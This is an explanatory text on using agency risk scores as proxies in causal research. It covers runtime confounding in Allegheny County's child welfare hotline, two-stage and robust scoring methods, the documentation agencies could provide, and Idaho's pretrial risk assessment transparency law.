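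Drug safety researchers used ten health databases to test hundreds of drug-outcome pairs for which it was already known whether the drug caused the outcome, including many where it did not. They found that bias was common and that ordinary confidence intervals and p-values were often badly wrong. Finding no effect on one negative control outcome is therefore only modest reassurance. Proximal causal inference can use such an outcome to correct the estimate, but it also needs a second kind of proxy.

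### When a model can train on records that it cannot use later

Sometimes an agency has the right records for building a score but cannot use all of them when it calculates one. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, call this problem runtime confounding and study it in Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. The county records what callers allege, but its software could not analyze a call in time to help the screener. The county may also want to keep race out of the score, even if race influenced past decisions. If the developers leave these confounders out, the predictions will be biased.

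In a hypothetical example, 1,000 families have identical county records, and half the calls about them describe something serious. Without an investigation, 50% of the families in the serious cases and 10% of the others would have another referral. Screeners investigate 80% of the serious cases and 20% of the rest. A model fitted to the uninvestigated families would predict a risk of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, because most of the serious cases are missing from that group. The actual risk without an investigation, averaged over all 1,000 families, is 30%.

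The remedy has two stages. Developers first use all the information, including the allegations, to predict what would happen to every family without an investigation. They then fit a second model to those predictions, using only the permitted inputs. In the example, the first model gives 50% and 10%, and the second averages them to 30%. Coston and colleagues prefer a version that also estimates each family's chance of being investigated and uses it to correct the first model's predictions.

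The researchers tested the methods on more than 30,000 calls by predicting which families the county would offer services if it investigated them. The mean squared error was 0.290 for the usual method, 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the corrected version. The improvement is clear, but none of the models predicted well, since giving every family a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.250 for a yes-or-no outcome.

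The two-stage score gives the screener an accurate prediction, but it is a poor proxy for researchers to use. All 1,000 families in the example have a score of 30%, so adjusting for it does nothing. Without the investigation, the investigated families would have had a referral rate of 42%, compared with 18% for the others, and that 24-point difference would remain. Adjusting for the first-stage predictions of 50% and 10% would remove it. An agency that builds scores this way should give researchers the first-stage predictions. They are unsuitable for a live hotline, which needs scores in real time, but they can be used in a study of past cases.

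### Scores that allow for unrecorded confounders

The two-stage method assumes that the agency recorded everything that influenced its decisions, but caseworkers often act on things they never write down, such as how well a homeless person seems to be coping. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this situation.

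Developers who want to predict people's risk if left untreated can observe it only among those who went untreated. They usually give more weight to untreated people whose records resemble those of treated people. The right weight depends on each person's true chance of going untreated, which is unknown if caseworkers used unrecorded information to decide whom to treat. Edmonds and colleagues let the true odds of going untreated differ from the estimated odds by up to a factor of Γ. If the estimated odds are 4 to 1 (80%) and Γ is 2, the true odds may be anywhere from 2 to 1 (67%) to 8 to 1 (89%). They then choose the score that predicts best in the worst case within these limits.

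Two further conditions rule out implausible cases. The first requires the reweighted group to resemble the whole population on recorded characteristics. The second assumes that caseworkers, on average, used their extra knowledge to help people at higher risk. Developers can drop the second if they doubt it, but someone who knows the agency still has to choose Γ, as in any sensitivity analysis.

The researchers tested the method on 15 public datasets, to which they added artificial treatment decisions that depended on the outcome. With the strongest confounding, the method had an average calibration error of 0.167, compared with 0.235 for a standard method. Without confounding, it did worse than ordinary weighting, with errors of 0.074 to 0.117 instead of 0.061, so setting Γ too high makes the score less accurate.

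The gain is much smaller for a researcher who needs a proxy. Under the strongest confounding, the correlation between the score's ranking and the best possible ranking rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. Better calibration alone does not help with adjustment. The method also cannot recover a confounder that nobody recorded, because people with the same records still get the same score, whatever a caseworker noticed about them. It may still help an agency decide whom to house first.

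### What an agency should document

Many problems with borrowed scores would be easier to detect if agencies documented them better. The table lists the minimum that a researcher needs.

| What to document | What it helps a researcher decide |
|---|---|
| Inputs, and the date of the latest record in each score | Whether the treatment could have changed the score |
| Label and prediction window | Whether the score predicts the study's outcome over the right period |
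| Training population, and who in it received the treatment | Whether the score mixes treated and untreated risk |
| Version history | Whether scores from different years are comparable |
| Rules for missing data | Whether a low score could simply mean that there are few records |
| Known errors and their dates | Which scores to exclude or ask the agency to recalculate |

Dates and versions matter even when an agency has published its weights. A researcher could not have learned from the AFST's list of covariates that database queries were returning false zeros. Allegheny County already provides this kind of documentation for its synthetic data, on a public page that describes where the data came from, how the team processed them, what they are suitable for and what is wrong with them.

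Agencies withhold details for several reasons. They may worry about identifying people, or lack permission to release data from another organization. According to KTVB, an Idaho television station, some governments have also claimed that a pretrial tool's methodology is a trade secret and therefore exempt from public records requests. These reasons justify withholding individual records and perhaps a vendor's weights. They are much weaker for the items in the table, which don't describe particular people. A vendor could object to listing the inputs, but would find it harder to argue that the date of the latest record is commercially valuable.

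Idaho has required transparency in pretrial risk tools since July 2019, under a law that EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes as the first of its kind. Under the Idaho Code (2026), everything a developer used to build or validate such a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, as must records and written policies on its use. When a court considers a score, the parties to the case can review all the data and calculations behind the defendant's result. LegalFix's *Section 19-1910* (2019) shows that developers and users cannot invoke trade secrets to avoid handing over the material in a lawsuit.

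The original bill would have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected groups before anyone used it, its sponsor writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*. The final law does not contain that requirement.

Idaho's disclosure law covers only tools that inform bail or conditions of release, so it would not help a researcher there inspect hospitalization scores or child welfare scores like Allegheny County's. It also makes no exception for confidential records. That causes little difficulty for a tool built from criminal history, but if a pretrial tool used addiction treatment records, the disclosure requirement would conflict with federal privacy law.
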